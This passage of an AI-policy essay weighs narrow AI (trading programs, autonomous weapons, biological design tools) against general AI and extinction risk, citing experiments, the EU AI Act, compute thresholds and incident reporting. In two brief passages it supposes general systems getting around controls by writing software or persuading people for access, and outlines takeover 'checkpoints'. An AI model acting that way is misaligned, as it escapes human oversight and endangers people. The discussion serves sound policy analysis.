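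As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, the ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Instead, they rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. They also rose slightly in the third, but that increase could have been due to chance.

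There was one contrary result in the second experiment, where people who had read the existential headlines thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many will produce some striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not appear again in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

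Every group in that last experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Gilardi concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people forget other dangers. It is much weaker evidence about autonomous weapons or trading, because the immediate harms in the experiments were problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Participants could also give every danger a high rating, whereas a minister with ten officials has to choose which ones they work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the similar criticism that the result doesn't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues,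 who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

Warning of extinction may not be an effective way to get the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. If these results are typical, public pressure is unlikely to explain why governments concentrate on the most advanced models.

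*Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk from AI was under discussion in the White House and 10 Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. But on 1 November, the day the summit opened, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons, by 164 votes to 5. Governments were evidently able to work on both issues at once. A non-binding resolution takes little effort, though, and nobody can know what states would have done about these weapons without the debate about general AI.

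A better test would compare the officials, research money and parliamentary time that governments devoted to AGI and to narrow AI before and after 2023. Without these figures, the claim that AGI has drawn policymakers away from narrow AI is plausible but unproven. The claim is doubtful for trading, because market regulators were never likely to work on AGI.

### Whether anyone governs these systems

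Automated trading is already regulated, and the main US and European rules apply whether or not a program counts as AI. Those rules have gaps, especially for cryptocurrencies.

The rules on autonomous weapons are much weaker, and the 2026 conference in Geneva left the legal status of any future instrument undecided. This weakens the EU's reason for leaving military AI to international law, even if it is the more appropriate framework.

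An AI law can exclude a weapon because other rules cover it, even if those rules are inadequate. The EU's AI Act was probably the wrong place to fix this, since it would not have bound Russia, China or the US. EU states could still jointly adopt limits on their own weapons without waiting for the UN talks in Geneva.

### Why policy took this shape

Large imagined stakes are one explanation for the focus on general AI. An expected-value calculation multiplies the harm from an event by its probability. With invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance of a narrow-AI disaster that kills 10,000 people, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that a superintelligent AI kills all 8 billion:

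Narrow disaster: 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 expected deaths

Extinction: 0.00001 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000 expected deaths

Extinction comes out 80 times worse despite its tiny probability. Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. They note that societies do not spend most of their money on stopping asteroids, though an asteroid could also end humanity.

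The comparison is a little unfair, because extinction is a finite harm and many researchers do not consider it so unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as extinction from human-level AI at 5%, though that number is an opinion. Total harm is also the wrong thing to compare when deciding what to work on next. People who want to prevent deaths need to know how much their work would change each risk. If a year's work would halve the risk of the narrow disaster, it would save 500 expected lives. If the same work reduced the risk of extinction by a thousandth of its value, it would save 80. The effect of such work is especially hard to estimate for superintelligence.

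General-purpose models have also changed much faster than most trading programs, and anyone can try a new one within minutes of its release. The companies that make them often talk about AGI because, as Transformer points out, the prospect of it justifies their huge valuations. Some critics suspect that talk of extinction suits these companies because it makes their products seem powerful and distracts from present harms. That may be true, but such talk has also brought them rules, audits and reporting duties that most makers of narrow systems do not have.

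General AI also draws attention because it makes a more vivid story than, for example, a fault in the data that a bond-trading program uses. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one expert said that books about superintelligence contain wonderful stories, which make the subject easy to discuss, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

Divided jurisdiction is another reason AI policy tends to leave out weapons and trading algorithms. The officials who draft AI laws usually work in a technology ministry, while the defence ministry buys missiles and an independent agency oversees the stock exchange. Leaving those fields out of an AI law avoids duplicate rules and disputes with other agencies, but it also leaves nobody responsible for comparing failures across fields.

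Secrecy also keeps military systems out of the discussion. Academics can put thousands of questions to a commercial language model and publish the answers, but they have no such access to a Patriot missile battery. The public learned what the Pentagon's latest targeting doctrine says about AI only because a journalist obtained a copy.

Finally, people tend to stop calling software AI once it works reliably, as happened with autopilots and chess programs. The AI Act's introduction similarly excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The selling program of 2010 would probably not have counted as AI under that definition, although it acted without supervision and helped start a crash. The exclusion is sensible because the law would otherwise cover every spreadsheet, but anyone who uses such a definition to count disasters caused by AI will miss many failures of automation.

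### The case for concentrating on general models

The designer of a trading program knows which market it will trade in, but the developer of a language model cannot list everything its customers will do with it. The same model may draft a bank's letters, write code for a power company and help a stranger plan a poisoning. A fault in it could therefore appear in many industries at once. Each industry has a regulator, but before the recent AI laws no regulator was responsible for the model they share, so it is reasonable for new laws to start with the model.

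General systems may also get around controls that would stop a narrow one, for example by writing software or persuading people to give them access, so a reader can accept that narrow systems are dangerous and still worry more about general ones. But *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* argues that AI could threaten humanity's existence without being general or reaching human level.

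There are also reasons to worry less about narrow systems. Governments usually restrict technologies that do obvious damage, and they already regulate finance heavily to prevent losses much smaller than a catastrophe. A bug in power-grid software is also a fairly predictable danger, so engineers can prepare for it. The history of trading rules partly supports this view. Regulators fixed many of the faults behind the 2010 crash, but in August 2015 the new trading pauses made some funds harder to price. Institutions do learn, but often only after an accident, and the first serious accident with autonomous weapons may kill thousands of people.

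The argument is weakest for weapons because governments want them, and may reward a contractor for building a faster drone even if they would punish a bank for running a dangerous trading program.

Some rules would reduce the risks from both narrow and general AI. Richards and colleagues describe "checkpoints" that a superintelligent AI would have to pass before it could kill everyone, one of which is autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction. They say that governments building such weapons would be cause for alarm with or without superintelligence. Limiting what software may do with a weapon therefore protects people from crude programs today and would make a takeover by a more capable one harder. Other rules involve trade-offs. For example, Richards and colleagues say that restricting the open release of AI models might keep dangerous models from people who would misuse them, but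 also make it harder for outsiders to inspect models or compete with large companies.

### Biological design tools

Policymakers did notice one kind of narrow AI early, biological design tools. These programs are trained on protein structures or DNA sequences, and scientists use them to predict how molecules will behave or to design new ones. They could speed up the search for medicines, but also help someone make a toxin or a virus more dangerous. Turchin and Denkenberger imagined a "biohacker" using narrow AI to identify the most dangerous genomes and produce several viruses at once. That would still require laboratory skill, equipment and materials, which software does not provide.

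President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The lower threshold made a practical difference. The usual estimate for a model of this type is:

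Training operations ≈ 6 × size of the model × amount of training data

Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute in California released in February 2025, has about 40 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training it therefore took about 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²), or roughly 2 × 10²⁴, operations. That is more than 20 times the revoked biological threshold of 10²³, but below the EU's general threshold of 10²⁵ and California's of 10²⁶. A law with only a general threshold like these would not cover Evo 2, even if it were more useful to a bioweapons programme than a much larger chatbot.

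Evo 2's developers trained it without data on viruses that infect people, animals and plants, to make misuse harder. A computation threshold does not require this precaution, and someone might add the missing data later. The threshold can also miss small but capable tools. AlphaFold 2, which transformed the prediction of protein structures, needed fewer than 10²³ operations.

Orders for synthetic DNA are another possible control point. Most people who want a new piece of DNA order it from a company, and many of these companies check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the screening software missed many of them. The team helped the software's suppliers fix it, but about 3% of the designs most likely to work still got through. Like an exchange refusing an order, this check happens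 between the computer and the harm, and it doesn't depend on who designed the sequence or how.

Lawmakers can evidently regulate narrow AI when they can picture a severe harm and find a measurable threshold. Biological models were probably easier to regulate because they use much the same methods as language models, so computation can serve as the measure for both. It would be a useless threshold for weapons or trading, because nobody can tell what a program's owner permits it to do by measuring its training.

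### Rules that would cut across sectors

A rule based on delegated authority would start with what a system may do without approval. For a system that acts repeatedly, a regulator could estimate:

Harm before anyone stops it = harm per action × actions per minute × minutes until someone stops it

Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the program after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million, though this is only approximate because much of the loss came from selling the unwanted shares. The same formula works for a drone, counting people wrongly attacked instead of dollars lost. For systems above some level of possible harm, a regulator could require a written estimate, a limit on at least one of the three factors, and a named person who can switch the system off.

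A rule on authority would focus attention on the right systems, including those built with fixed rules. But it would work badly if the law counted any human approval as control. A company could then avoid the rule by hiring someone to press a button, much as people at a Patriot console accepted the software's output. Under the Commission's draft guidelines for the AI Act, human involvement doesn't change whether a use is on the high-risk list, so a developer cannot escape the rules just by adding a person. A rule on authority could follow the same principle by counting approval only if the person has enough time and information to refuse.

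However, the formula cannot estimate how several firms' programs will interact, and it offers no protection against a government that intends to do harm. It is best suited to failures of single systems, where existing engineering controls also work best, so it would mainly help fields that have not yet adopted those controls.

Shared incident reporting would address the lack of comparison between fields. The same mistakes recur in very different accidents, so a navy might learn from Knight or Citigroup about ignored warnings. NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from US aviation since 1976, which shows that people will report their own errors if the system protects them from punishment.

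Current AI reporting rules are much narrower. SB 53 requires the largest developers to report certain serious incidents with advanced models, usually within 15 days, and the AI Act will require reports about high-risk systems. Neither law covers armies. Armies could report incidents without revealing a weapon's weaknesses by waiting a while and then giving only the type of failure, such as "the display did not show that the system was in automatic mode". Reports alone would not show which systems are safest, because a careful organisation may report more incidents than a careless one. Regulators would also need to know how often each system was used.

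The most direct remedy for machines that act before people can react is to slow them down. The US stock exchange IEX delays orders by 350 millionths of a second, which reduces the advantage of the fastest traders but is far too short for anyone to think. A person would need at least several seconds, and a pause that long would make ordinary trading more expensive if it applied all day. The existing halts therefore apply only in emergencies.

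In war, a speed limit could be fatal if a missile is incoming, and the enemy might not obey it. A more practical rule would let software act quickly to defend a ship but require a delay before it attacked anything that wasn't an immediate threat. A market version might let programs cancel orders instantly but limit how fast they can build up a position, although this would not stop buyers from disappearing as they did in 2010. A single speed limit in an AI law would therefore be a mistake, because each field needs its own rules.

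### General models in weapons and trading

The distinction between narrow and general AI would become less useful if armies and trading firms replaced their narrow programs with general-purpose models. People have already let language models trade small sums, and US targeting doctrine anticipates systems that can initiate actions. But a large language model usually takes seconds to answer, which is too slow for high-frequency trading or some missile defence. In the near future, such a model is more likely to choose a target or decide to sell a block of shares, and leave a fast, narrow program to carry out the decision.

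Such a combination could fail in ways that neither part would alone. Suppose 50 funds ask the same language model whether a news report is bad for banks, and each passes the model's answer to a program that can sell within a second. If the model misclassifies the report, all 50 programs may act on the same mistake. Each program would be working correctly, and tests of each fund's software might find nothing wrong. In a targeting system, a general model might combine military intelligence in a way its users could not check and select the wrong building, and the weapon would then hit that building as designed.

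EU law has begun to deal with combinations of non-military AI systems. The draft guidelines treat several AI systems, including agents that act through linked steps, as a single system if they jointly influence a decision on the high-risk list. *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry, adds that if one of a system's purposes is high-risk, the whole system is. So a bank could not avoid the rules for credit scoring by building its scorer into a general assistant. But an assistant that only traded shares would still not be on the list.

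If a weapon or trading system used a general-purpose model, the model's developer would come under the AI Act's general-purpose chapter, provided it offered the model in the EU. That might lead to better testing of the model. But however capable the model was, an exclusively military system would still be outside the Act and trading would still not be on the high-risk list, because the exclusion and the list both depend on what people use a system for.
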